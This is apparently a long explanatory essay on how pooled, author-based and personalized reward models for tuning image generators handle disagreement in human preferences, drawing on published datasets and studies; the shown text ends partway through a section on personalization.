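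Careless votes are hard to tell from sincere disagreement, even when there are people to ask. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports a small study in which well-intentioned raters with clear guidelines agreed little when comparing answers to open-ended questions, however much the two chatbots differed in ability. The paper concludes that filtering raters by agreement may not work for such questions, since low agreement need not mean careless votes. Choosing the better of two fantasy illustrations is at least as open-ended.

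### What a pooled score measures

A Bradley-Terry fit turns the 18-to-7 poll into a score gap of ln(18/7) = 0.94, whether everyone slightly prefers the left image or two camps firmly prefer opposite images. A generator that always produces the left image would disappoint no user much in the first case, but in the second it would give 28% of users an image they firmly reject.

Votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but low-income students may lose their way of paying for college.

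The same can happen with images. Suppose 80% of people enjoy image A one point more than image B, and the other 20% enjoy B ten points more than A. Average enjoyment is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points higher for B. But A wins 80% of the votes, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts it ahead by ln 4 = 1.39. The pooled score and the average rank the images in opposite orders, which weakens the argument that a product for everyone needs only the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

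They also prove that pooled scores rank images by the average value people place on them if each person's departures from that average are independent from image to image and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every image. This is essentially the model behind the shared-standard view, in which each image has one quality and errors are of the same kind everywhere. If that view is true, it gives a good reason to trust pooled scores. But the model fails for images that divide people, since a bland landscape and a grotesque portrait may have the same average value but very different spreads around it.

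Pooled scores generally follow a voting rule called the Borda count. An image's Borda count is the share of votes it wins against each other image, averaged over all the other images. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks images in exactly the order of their Borda counts if there are enough votes, every pair comes up equally often, and the model can give each image any score.

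Suppose 60% of people rank three images A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Image | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Image A wins 60% of the votes against image B and 60% against image C, but B has the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The scores imply that B would beat A in 58% of votes, but A wins 60%. A generator tuned on these scores would learn to produce B.

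That may be a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks B last and 40% of people rank A last. But B leads only because C is in the dataset. Without C, A scores higher, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. How a reward model ranks two images can therefore depend on which other images were in its training data. Raters can also exploit this. If the 60% pretended to like B least, B's count would fall to 40%, and A would come first.

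The Borda count also undervalues images that divide people. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues gave each option a value between 0 and 1. Options above 0.8 were worth double to half the population and nothing to the other half, which left their average value unchanged. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average values. An uncontroversial option worth 0.79 wins about 89% of its comparisons, while a divisive one with an average value of 0.9 wins only about 50%. A generator tuned on such scores would favour inoffensive images even where divisive ones gave more enjoyment on average.

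They suggest fixing this with a reward model that outputs a spread of scores for each item instead of a single number. They tested it on ratings of chatbot answers in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on either kind alone, the items accounted for 89% or 77% of the variation in the model's scores. When they mixed the two without labeling which was which, that share fell to 53%. A wide spread therefore suggests that one score is covering more than one standard, though careless voting can also widen it.

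### Majority cycles

Sometimes no set of scores can even put the majority's choices in order. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three images as follows:

- Group 1: A, B, C
- Group 2: B, C, A
- Group 3: C, A, B

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these majorities is two thirds. Every person has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a loop, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

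Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same pattern of votes to show why no reward model with a single score can fit it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a two-thirds majority requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the three gaps must therefore add up to 3 ln 2, about 2.08. But for any scores at all,

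(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0

The best fit gives all three images the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A model that ranked them A, B, C would be right about two pairs and wrong about the third, for an average accuracy of 56%. A predictor that treated each pair separately would reach 67%. So a reward model with one score per image can fall short of the highest accuracy that raters' disagreement allows, no matter how much data it has.

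A larger reward model doesn't solve this and can make it more visible. If the list of numbers a model bases its scores on is too crude to distinguish two images, they get the same score, and the model misses real preferences between them. Dong and colleagues show that a richer list reduces this loss, but the model then distinguishes more of the images that form preference cycles, which it can't fit. In their experiments with ratings of jokes and sushi, the total loss was often lowest for lists of medium length.

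None of their experiments used images, and it is unclear how often cycles occur among generated images. If every possible ranking of three images were equally common, a large population would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. People who partly share a standard should produce fewer. The ten rankings of each test group in HPD v2 would allow a rough count. Until someone makes that count, we know that cycles limit what a single score can represent, but the limit may be minor in practice. The Borda count's other effects don't depend on cycles. In the example where B overtakes A, the majority's choices form a consistent order.

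### Tuning without a single score

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tune a generator without assuming that each image has a score. It starts from the probability that people prefer one image to another, and these probabilities need not fit together into a ranking. Tuning becomes a game between two generators, in which each is rewarded for producing images that people prefer to the other's and penalized for moving too far from the original generator. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a generator that no rival can beat once the penalty is included.

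The two voting examples, taken without the penalty, show how this differs from raising a score. When 60% of people prefer A to each of the other images, the equilibrium is to produce A every time, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit favours B. In the cycle, the equilibrium is to produce A, B and C equally often. Against that mix, a rival that always produced A would win two thirds of its comparisons with B, one third with C and half with A, so it would win half overall. The equilibrium still produces all three kinds of image, but it doesn't direct each kind to the people who like it.

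Diff.-NPO trains the generator to compete against earlier versions of itself. In each round, the generator produces eight images for a prompt and learns to favour the best over the worst. Training compares it with a blend of the original generator and the previous round's version. Using only the original would give ordinary DPO, while relying on the previous version alone would let the generator drift. An equal blend worked best overall.

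But the preferences came from five reward models, including PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, not from people. Hu and colleagues ranked the eight images with each model and averaged the five ranks. Ordering images by average rank is itself a Borda count of the five models' rankings. It puts each batch of eight images into a single order, so the labels within a batch can't contain a cycle. The theory allows for preferences that no score can represent, but the experiments didn't include any.

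The same five models then scored the results. On one set of prompts, SDXL tuned with Diff.-NPO beat the original SDXL in 77% of comparisons, averaged over the five models, while SDXL tuned with a comparable form of DPO won 72%. This is some evidence that Diff.-NPO is better at raising those scores. It doesn't show that people would prefer the images, and the individual scores give a reason for doubt. The Diff.-NPO version won 85% of comparisons on the aesthetic score but only 46% on CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, so the average hides a small loss of prompt fidelity.

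## The case for the prompt author's judgement

Pooling votes gives the person who wanted an image no more say than anyone else. A rival view holds that this person's judgement is the standard, because people generate images for a purpose and a prompt records only part of it. Someone who types "a cosy reading nook" may want a picture for a children's book or for a furniture catalogue, and a third-party rater has to guess which one the prompt author had in mind. If a thousand raters prefer an image that the author rejected, their votes show what other people like, but the image is still wrong for the author. On this view, tuning has gone too far when prompt authors start to like their images less, whatever a panel thinks of them.

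The case for the prompt author's judgement is most convincing when the image is about the author. In *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models for Self-expression of Mental Distress* (2025), people judged how well generated images expressed their own distress. Those who explained a high score mostly said that the image matched their emotional state, sense of self or inner thoughts, which nobody else could have checked. An automatic measure of how well images matched their text gave the highest score to the plainest of four prompt styles. Participants' favourite images came slightly more often from an "illustrator" style (31 of 100) than from the plain one (27). That difference is too small to mean much, but the automatic measure did not account for the feelings that participants were judging by.

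### What Pick-a-Pic found

Most prompts are less personal, and the main evidence about them comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset Kirstain and colleagues collected from people judging images made from their own prompts. The team tried showing four images, two images without ties, and two images with the option of a tie. They chose the last because people used it more and raters agreed more. For the test set, they drew 500 prompts, each by a different person, and took one pair of images for each prompt. Friends and colleagues of the team then judged the pairs, and the team counted how often these judgements matched the prompt author's.

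An answer earned one point if it matched the author's, half a point if exactly one of the two was a tie, and no points otherwise. The friends and colleagues scored 68.0%, PickScore scored 70.5% and random guessing scored 56.8%.

Random guessing scores above 50% because the scoring rule favors ties. Someone who always answers "tie" earns a full point on every real tie and half a point on every other pair. If 68 of the 500 pairs were ties, they would score (68 + 216)/500 = 56.8%, so about 14% of the authors' answers were probably ties.

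Kirstain and colleagues attribute the raters' modest score to missing information. The person writing the prompt has an idea, perhaps an incomplete one, and may leave details out of the prompt. Third-party raters are "oblivious to the original user's context, idea, and motivation". The team calls PickScore "superhuman" only in the sense that it outperforms people in this position, and concludes that datasets should record the choices of real users rather than those of expert raters.

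### What else could explain the shortfall

PickScore had the same prompts and images as the friends and colleagues, so missing information about the prompt author's intentions can't explain why they scored lower than it did. PickScore had probably learned what prompt authors generally like. The scoring may also have helped it, because the team adjusted how readily each model predicted a tie to suit the scoring rule, but made no such adjustment for people. The lead may also be luck, since with 500 pairs each score has a margin of error of up to about four points.

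The raters' 68% also doesn't seem low compared with other results. If they never answered "tie", they matched the author's choice on about 71% of the pairs where the author picked one image. The raters hired for ImageReward agreed with one another on only 65% of pairs. Pick-a-Pic's pairs may have been easier, since some compared different generators, but the result doesn't show that prompt authors are harder to predict than anyone else.

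Because each test pair has only one answer from one author, we can't separate the possible causes of the shortfall. The author may have wanted something that the prompt left out, or may have read the prompt just as the rater did but have different taste. The author may also have been careless or undecided, and might choose differently another day. If authors would repeat only 80% of their choices on a second look, then even someone who knew exactly what the authors wanted could predict only 80% to 89% of their choices, by the formula that links agreement to the best possible accuracy.

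An experiment could separate these causes by collecting four sets of choices on the same pairs:

- The author writes down what the image is for, then sees the pair and chooses.
- The author chooses again some weeks later, without seeing the earlier answer.
- Third-party raters who have only the prompt choose as they think the author would.
- Other third-party raters do the same after reading the author's note.

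Suppose the author's first choice matches 71% of the choices by raters who see only the prompt, 77% of those by raters who also see the author's note about their intent, and 85% of the author's own later choices. The six points gained from the note would measure the intent the author could put into words. The next eight would come from differences in taste and from wishes the author couldn't express. The last 15 would come from the author's inconsistency. The author has to write the note before seeing the images, because a note written afterwards may simply describe the image they like.

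No published study of generated images appears to have done all of this. Several have done parts of it, mostly with text.

### Partial tests

Disagreement between prompt authors and third-party raters means little until we know how often third-party raters disagree with one another about the same items. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) measured both on a site where people ask two anonymous chatbots about a picture and vote for the better answer. Leaving out ties, PhD students matched the users' votes 72% of the time and one another's 77% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 56% and 59%. These gaps are only three to five points, and with 100 conversations they could be chance. But many questions on the site have correct answers, such as homework problems and requests to read text in a picture. Users' unstated wishes probably matter more when they ask for an image.

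*Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports a similar check on text answers, with mixed results. In one set of comparisons, two experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time but with the users only 72.8% and 77.8% of the time. In another set, the experts agreed with each other 79.4% of the time and with the users 73.8% and 83.1% of the time. The paper attributes the gap mostly to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. If so, the person who asked the question was sometimes a worse judge than the experts.

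Telling raters about the prompt author's intent seems to make them agree slightly more. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people compare chatbot answers to vague questions such as "Is coffee good for you?" Some raters saw only the question, while others also saw details about the person asking, such as whether they had high blood pressure. Without the details, individual judgements matched the majority of three raters 66% to 71% of the time, depending on which two chatbots were compared. With the details, the rate was higher for all three pairs of chatbots, by 2.7, 4.3 and 5.3 percentage points, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the chatbots also saw the details before answering, the increases ranged from 3.0 to 8.7 points, and only the largest was significant.

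The informed raters first had to check each answer against each detail, so some of the increase in agreement may come from the checklist. Language models invented the details, so no real person had asked the question with those needs in mind. The experiment shows that informed raters agree more with one another, but it can't show whether they come closer to what an author wants.

In *Understanding Subjectivity through the Lens of Motivational Context in Model-Generated Image Satisfaction*, Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a stated purpose as a stand-in for the prompt author's intent. Nine raters in three groups scored images for 1,338 prompts on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, one group judged the images as presentation slides, another as phone backgrounds and the third as T-shirt graphics. One picture of a hedgehog averaged 3.3 as a T-shirt graphic but 2.0 as a phone background.

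| Comparison | Agreement (adapted Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Within phone backgrounds | 0.35 |
| Within slides | 0.44 |
| Within T-shirts | 0.45 |
| T-shirts and phone backgrounds | 0.29 |
| Phone backgrounds and slides | 0.30 |
| Slides and T-shirts | 0.46 |

The within-purpose figures compare one rater with the average of the others, while the between-purpose figures compare the averages of whole groups. Group averages contain less error, so if purpose made no difference, the between-purpose figures should be clearly higher, at around 0.6 by a rough Spearman-Brown calculation. They are much lower, which suggests that purpose changed the ratings, especially for phone backgrounds. But alpha also falls if people score everything lower for one purpose, and nine raters are too few for a firm conclusion.

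A rater who is given a description of the author may still not judge as the author would. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, asked language models to predict people's preferences from short descriptions of those people. The models' answers agreed poorly and inconsistently with what the people had said, and third-party humans did about as well as the models. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared the emotions writers reported in their own texts with the emotions other people labelled there. Third-party raters often misread the writers, though they did better when they shared the writer's demographic background. Language models did better than the human raters on nearly every test. But like PickScore, they had no access to the author's mind, so a model's lead over third-party raters isn't a sign that it has found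 what the author intended.

### How third-party datasets widen the gap

Third-party raters can usually read the author's own words, but in HPD v2 they mostly couldn't. Wu and colleagues took most of their prompts from DiffusionDB, a large public collection of prompts by users of image generators, and had ChatGPT rewrite them. They told ChatGPT to remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, such as resolution, light, image quality, authors and online platforms, and to describe the rest in one sentence.

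One user asked for the goddess Isis as a high-fantasy Renaissance oil painting in the style of two named artists. The rewritten prompt was "The image depicts a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis." Another user asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, and the rewritten prompt kept Solo but left out Redford.

The team had good reasons for rewriting the prompts. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB named the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned ArtStation, a website for artists' portfolios. A generator whose training data lacked those names can't use them, so including them would make comparisons unfair. Some prompts also contradicted themselves, which could confuse raters. The team also gave the generators the rewritten prompts, so raters judged each image against the text used to make it. That makes HPD v2 a reasonable test of how generators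 handle short, plain descriptions. But no user had asked for those images, and the person who wanted a Renaissance oil painting might have rejected all of them.

The written guidelines took raters further from what the author had asked for. In one example, the prompt asked for a cat with two horns, and raters were to prefer a well-drawn cat with elf ears to a blurry, malformed alternative. Raters were also warned that machine translation could garble names, so at least some of them were reading a translation of ChatGPT's summary of what the author had typed.

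Some researchers try to narrow the gap by giving raters an imaginary purpose. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) asked raters to imagine that they needed an image for a project presentation and had written the prompt with their coworkers. In this scenario, two designers had each sketched some options, and the rater chose whose sketches to show the group. Each designer's sketches were eight images from one generator.

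Three raters judged each comparison on a five-point scale. All three gave the same answer for about 60% of prompts taken from photo captions, but for only 28.5% of prompts that real users typed into a demo. When only the side they preferred is counted, and not how strongly they preferred it, all three agreed on 45.8% of real prompts, compared with 64% to 69% of captions. Arabzadeh and colleagues suspect that real prompts ask more for style, quality and "vibes". This fits the idea that users leave much unsaid, although prompts about style would also divide raters who understood them perfectly. The imaginary presentation gives all the raters the same purpose, but that purpose needn't be the prompt author's. The team also logged which images the demo's users liked, downloaded or shared. They used these records to build an automatic measure, but didn't compare the users' choices with the raters'.

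If prompt authors and third-party raters had very different standards, a reward model trained on one group's choices should predict the other's badly. Published accuracy figures allow a rough check. The table below includes HPS, an earlier model by Wu's team trained on about 25,000 choices by users of an image generator on Discord.

| Reward model | Learned from | Pick-a-Pic test (prompt authors) | ImageReward test (hired raters) | HPD v2 test (hired raters) |
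|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Hired raters | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% |
| HPS | Discord users | 66.7% | 61.2% | 77.6% |
| PickScore | Prompt authors | 70.5% | 62.9% | 79.8% |

ImageReward is worst at predicting prompt authors' choices and best at predicting those of its own hired raters, as the view predicts. But PickScore, which learned only from prompt authors, predicts the choices of HPD v2's hired raters better than ImageReward does, and slightly better than those raters predicted one another's. Prompt authors and third-party raters must therefore like many of the same things. Kirstain and colleagues point out that PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, is more than five times larger than that of the other two models, so the amount of data may explain part of PickScore's lead.

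### Objections and replies

Prompt authors who volunteer their choices are an unusual group. Pick-a-Pic's volunteers came through social media and supplied an average of 133 training examples each. Wu and colleagues found that 4.7% of the distinct prompts occurred more than 50 times each and accounted for 34.9% of the examples. That is roughly 1,800 prompts, with an average of over 100 examples each. Because the app kept each winner on screen, one image could also win many comparisons in a row.

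Kirstain's team anticipated some of this. They limited each person to 1,000 interactions, a cap they raised from time to time, and gave examples less weight in training the more often their prompt occurred. The weighting stops a single prompt from dominating, but someone who wrote hundreds of prompts still counts far more than someone who wrote one. However, HPD v2 relied on 57 contractors, who represent the public no better.

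People may also overrate their own work. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024), in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, ran a competition for images made with DALL-E 3 that paid $25 for each of the ten best. On a scale from 0 to 10, creators scored their own entries 1.7 to 2.0 points higher than other people scored them. These other raters could see all of the creator's prompts and discarded images, so they knew more about the creator's intent than third-party raters usually do.

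Some of that difference may reflect sincere preference, because creators could generate several images and submit the one they liked best. The same doubt arises in *Roleplay-doh* (2024), where counsellors designed simulated therapy patients. They saw more improvement from the principles they had added than outside counsellors did, either from pride or because they knew what they were aiming for. A general fondness for one's own work does little harm in Pick-a-Pic, where both images come from the author's prompt, but it would distort a test that asked authors to compare their images with other people's.

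Prompt authors can be careless as well as proud. In *GenAI Arena* (2024), experts reviewed 350 votes by users of a site for comparing image and video generators, and found 93% of them clearly or vaguely reasonable. This is some reassurance, but the test was lenient, because either choice would pass when the two outputs were close in quality.

A deeper difficulty is that prompt authors often don't know what they want until they see it. Arabzadeh and colleagues point out that many people use generators early in a project, to explore possibilities, and Pick-a-Pic's users could edit their prompts freely. This weakens the author's judgement as a check on tuning. If a generator tuned towards glossy images also leads its users to want gloss, they will keep approving the results. A defender can reply that a changed mind is still the author's, and that developers should ask for a verdict at the end.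 Even then, a note written before the author saw any images would help to reveal the change.

Many images are also meant for other people. The designer of a poster can say whether it matches the plan, but can only predict whether passers-by will like it. The author knows who the audience is, which a random panel doesn't, but asking members of that audience would be a better test. The author's judgement is therefore a better standard for personal images, such as a phone background, than for a book cover.

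Finally, prompt authors are hard to consult when developers need them. By the time a tuned generator makes new images, the people who wrote the test prompts have gone. Kirstain's team had this problem when they tested whether it was worthwhile to choose the best of 100 images with PickScore. They used prompts from Pick-a-Pic but had friends and colleagues judge the results. These raters preferred PickScore's choice to an ordinary image from the same prompt 71.4% of the time, which is weak evidence of what the prompt authors would have preferred. Public voting sites can avoid the problem by asking people to judge images they have just requested.

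A cheaper compromise comes from web search, where *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) recommends collecting a fairly small set of judgements from real searchers and using it to test third-party labellers, whether people or language models. The labellers with the least training matched the searchers worst, and third-party labels missed cases in which someone was only trying to reach a particular site. Developers of image generators could test their panels and reward models in the same way, against a few hundred choices by people who had just written the prompts.

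## The case for many standards, one for each person or group

Two people who write the same prompt may want different images. A third view holds that this is normal because each person, or each group of like-minded people, has their own standard, and that a pooled score doesn't represent any particular one. Tuning can then go too far for one user while still improving the images for another.

### Krea's argument against pooled taste

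Krea, a company that sells image-generation tools, released the weights of the generator FLUX.1 Krea on 31 July 2025. Its release post, quoted in *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), tries to explain the "AI look", the shiny, bright style with waxy skin and blurred backgrounds that many generators share. Krea partly blames the scoring models that developers use to select training images. It found that LAION Aesthetics, a popular scoring model, gives higher scores to pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright images.

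Krea also argues against pooling ratings from people with different tastes. Suppose one user loves high fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings. A developer could use either user's ratings alone to tune a generator to excel at that user's style, but merging the two sets gives a standard that is "not biased enough to make either party happy". Krea accepts that large and varied data help with text rendering, anatomy and prompt fidelity, where it thinks there is an objective right answer, but it calls mixing different aesthetic tastes "almost adversarial".

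Pooling people's votes can produce a compromise. Suppose 45% of people like fashion photographs best, drawings least, and a blend of the two in between. Another 45% have the reverse order. The last 10% like the blend best and split evenly over the other two. The blend beats each pure style by 55% to 45%, so it gets the highest pooled score, and a generator tuned on that score will learn a style that only 10% of people like best. Krea assumes that people lose a lot by getting their second choice, but votes alone don't measure that loss.

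Krea's remedy was to tune the generator to its team's own taste. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, a release post by Krea's partner Black Forest Labs, calls the result "opinionated". Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, since a distinctive look helps to sell a generator and Black Forest Labs sells commercial licences for this one. The post also says that the generator matches one of the company's closed models in human preference assessments, which pool people's ratings. If so, following one team's taste did little to lower average approval. That could be because many people share the team's taste or because the usual reward models are poor guides to average taste, and neither explanation requires many standards.

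A generator with one strong aesthetic also replaces the crowd's standard with the company's. That helps users only if they can choose among several such generators. *The rise of opinionated models* predicts that users will have that choice and that animation studios will build their own generators.

Krea itself has since put more weight on user control. When it introduced Krea 2, its next generator, in May 2026, the company complained that most generators return something "polished, safe, and nice" (Krea, 2026). *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues) describes a system meant to cover many styles. Users can supply reference images and set how strongly each one influences the result. A language model also expands short prompts into detailed ones, and it is trained partly with a reward for visual variety among the resulting images. This reward had to offset the team's other rewards,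 and when it was too small, the images quickly became more alike.

Krea still uses pooled judgement. The last stage of training uses a "general aesthetic model" based on preferences collected from people in the company, and the report cites Krea 2's place in the top ten of a public leaderboard.

### When the prompt asks for an ugly image

Krea wants generators to have better taste, but Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object to developers imposing any taste against a user's instructions. They accept that a population has a statistical average preference, but argue that a generator tuned to it serves "an imaginary, abstract person" and may refuse an actual user who wants something bleak, blurred or grotesque. They point out that Expressionism and other movements were rejected at first for breaking with the taste of their time, and that Dada deliberately used ugliness to protest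 against war.

One test of reward models used 300 ordinary captions from COCO, a standard collection of photographs with descriptions. It also used 12 aspects of image quality, such as lighting, colour and emotion, from the rating guidelines of an existing dataset. For each caption, two to four of these aspects were chosen at random, and a language model rewrote the caption to describe an image that the guidelines would rate as bad in those aspects. One rewritten prompt describes a dim street where a faded red bus is barely visible and the scene evokes loneliness.

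Ten generators then made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model picked which of the two images better matched the rewritten prompt, and its judgements agreed well with people's (weighted kappa of 0.80). Guo and colleagues then checked which image each reward model scored higher when given the rewritten prompt.

| Scoring model | Learned from | Matched the reference choice |
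|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | Images and captions, no preferences | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | Images and captions, no preferences | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Prompt authors | 85.1% |
| HPS | Discord users | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Hired raters | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | Mainly hired raters | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Mainly hired raters | 38.1% |

For the lonely bus, HPSv3 gave 14.56 to the ordinary picture and 11.89 to the one that matched the prompt. BLIP-L and CLIP-L, the two models with no preference training, did best, so the prompts were not too complicated for small models to follow. The other figures published with these accuracies imply that the image made from the rewritten prompt was the right answer in nearly every pair. A scorer that gave bad images higher scores would therefore also have done well, but there is no obvious reason why BLIP-L and CLIP-L would do that.

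The models trained on people's ratings of images they had requested themselves did better than those trained mainly on hired raters' judgments. The models differ in many other ways, but this result fits the earlier argument that third-party raters miss part of what users want.

Tuning on such scores makes generators less likely to produce unattractive images when prompted to. Guo and colleagues measured how far the HPSv3 score fell from the image for the original caption to the image for the rewritten prompt, scoring both against the original caption. A large fall means the generator made the image as unattractive as the rewritten prompt specified. The average fall was 3.2 points for Flux Dev but only 1.1 for DanceFlux, a version tuned on HPS v2.1 and a measure of prompt fidelity. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's second image followed the rewritten prompt no better than its first. Tuning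 Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore reduced its fall from 5.2 points to 2.8.

FLUX.1 Krea fell the most in the Flux family, by 4.4 points. Guo and colleagues suggest that either its less heavily tuned starting point or its more particular aesthetic preserved its range. Google's Nano Banana fell the most of all, by 9.4 points, although its ordinary images were excellent. Guo and colleagues use this result to answer the objection that a generator for the public should please the majority. They argue that a generator can make attractive images by default and still make ugly ones on request, so the majority need not give anything up.

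This is good evidence that some reward models favor beautiful images over ones that match the prompt, but it is weaker evidence for many standards. People and the reference model largely agreed about which image matched the request, and the experiment needed that shared standard to find the fault. The prompts were also artificial, and it is unclear how often real users ask for images like these.

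The test on paintings is closer to a dispute about taste. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while attractive generated images often score 10 to 15. About 10,000 real artworks also scored well below generated images on average. The reward models were trained mostly on photographs and generated images, so the paintings may have scored low because they were unlike the training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause matters little to artists, because tuning image generators on these scores discourages their styles either way.

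### How well a model can learn one person's taste

If standards differ between people, a model should predict a person's choices better when it is given information about that person. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of this on recent images. Its dataset, PAM∃LA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images made with FLUX.2 and Nano Banana, generators chosen to keep artifacts rare. About 2,000 of the images imitate artworks, and the rest are photographic scenes from fields such as architecture, fashion and food.

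Fifteen people rated each image, and the roughly 200 raters judged an average of 365 images each. They saw one image at a time with its prompt and moved a slider between "bad" and "excellent". The instructions asked them to consider how beautiful the image was and how much they liked it, so the ratings reflect personal taste more than technical quality.

The team trained a model to predict each rating from the image, its prompt, a description of its content and style, and a description of the rater, including age and gender. The model also has a list of numbers for each rater, called a user embedding. Training adjusts this list to capture what the rater's description leaves out.

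A new user has no embedding, so the model borrows one from similar people. The new user first rates 15 images. A standard image model converts each image i into a list of numbers v_i, and the user's profile is the average of these lists, weighted by the ratings r_i:

p = Σ r_i·v_i / Σ r_i

The model finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and averages their embeddings. If s_n is the similarity between the new user and known user n, that user's weight is

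w_n = exp(s_n/0.1) / Σ exp(s_j/0.1)

where the sum covers all five. Someone with a similarity of 0.9 therefore counts about 2.7 times as much as someone with 0.8.

One weakness of this profile is that it never moves away from an image, even one the user hated. An image rated 20 still pulls the profile towards itself, a quarter as strongly as one rated 80. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (2025) similarly criticises earlier personalized models for overlooking what people dislike.

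For 27 new users, the model predicted which of two images a user had rated higher with 66.3% accuracy. HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, was 64.3% accurate, and ImageReward was 59.8% accurate.

Even this two-point lead may overstate the benefit of personalization. Maerten and colleagues trained their model on PAM∃LA but used HPSv3 without further training, so part of the lead may come from training on the same kind of images and ratings as in the test. They also report accuracies on the test users for 11 combinations of settings, ranging from 63.7% to the headline figure of 66.3%. With 20 or 25 rated images from each new user instead of 15, accuracy was at most 65.1%. More information about a person should help, so part of the peak at 15 is probably luck.

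A fairer test compares the model with a version that lacks user embeddings but still has the user's age and other details. The team ran this test on PAM∃LA and two older datasets, one of artworks and one of photographs, and averaged the results. The embeddings raised accuracy from 71.2% to 73.1% for known users. New users' embeddings came from five people with similar tastes, and using them lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 70.6%.

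### What a small gain means

Average accuracy understates the effect of personalization, which can't help much on pairs where nearly everyone agrees. Maerten and colleagues therefore looked at pairs on which users had opposite preferences. Any single score shared by all users gets 50% on these pairs, because it is right about one user and wrong about the other. Their model got 61.4% for known users and 55.2% for new ones, so it had learned something about individual taste, though not much about the taste of new users.

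These figures are consistent with the small overall gain. If users had opposite preferences in 40% of comparisons, raising accuracy on those comparisons from 50% to 55.2% would raise overall accuracy by 2.1 points.

Many of the remaining errors involve pairs of images that a user rated almost equally. Exact ties are rare on a slider, so a 61 against a 60 counts as a preference. When the team ignored pairs whose ratings differed by less than about one step between the slider's labels, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. HPSv3 also improved, and the gap between the two models widened only slightly. The increase therefore mainly reflects that clear preferences are easier to predict, including those most people share.

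Private taste could still be large despite a gain of only two points. The model may have had too few ratings to learn each person's taste, or may have represented it in the wrong way. People may also rate inconsistently, which would limit even a perfect model of the person, just as it limits predictions of prompt authors' choices. Distinguishing these explanations requires a measure of how consistent the raters were, which Maerten and colleagues don't report. Repeated ratings from the same people can provide one, as later evidence on the stability of taste shows.

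For now, a developer who replaces a good general reward model with this kind of personalized one should expect only a slight improvement for new users. In a separate study, known users preferred images optimized for them, but also by a modest margin.

### Other personalized reward models

Other teams report larger gains, but much depends on what they compared their models with.

Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, built PIGReward, which describes a user's taste in words. One vision-language model takes several of the user's past choices and writes a reason for each. A second uses these reasons to write criteria that seem to matter to this user, scores two new images on them and picks a winner. On Pick-a-Pic, PIGReward picked the image the user preferred 63.8% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the best model without access to the user's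 past choices. PIGReward's base model, given the same past choices but no special training, scored 61.5%.

The Pick-a-Pic result doesn't show that PIGReward beats a properly tested general model, because the non-personal baselines look suspiciously weak. PickScore scored only 51.0% in this comparison, although Kirstain's team had measured 70.5% on a different Pick-a-Pic test. HPS v2 scored 6.7% in the version without ties, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

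The same team created PIGBench, for which 75 people each ranked several sets of four images, each set made from a vague prompt. PIGReward scored 84.9% on it, against 67.9% for the best general model. But the team had removed image sets that seemed unlikely to divide people, which strongly favors personalization. The reported percentages are also consistent with a test of only 53 or 106 comparisons, which would give each a margin of error of roughly 7 to 13 points.

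The best comparison so far comes from Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*. Their method, PAT, assumes that people judge images on the same features but give them different weights. A vision-language model first checked 50,000 images for 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colours and moods. The team compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a scorer to rate any image on each one. A user's reward for an image is then a weighted sum,

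r = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀

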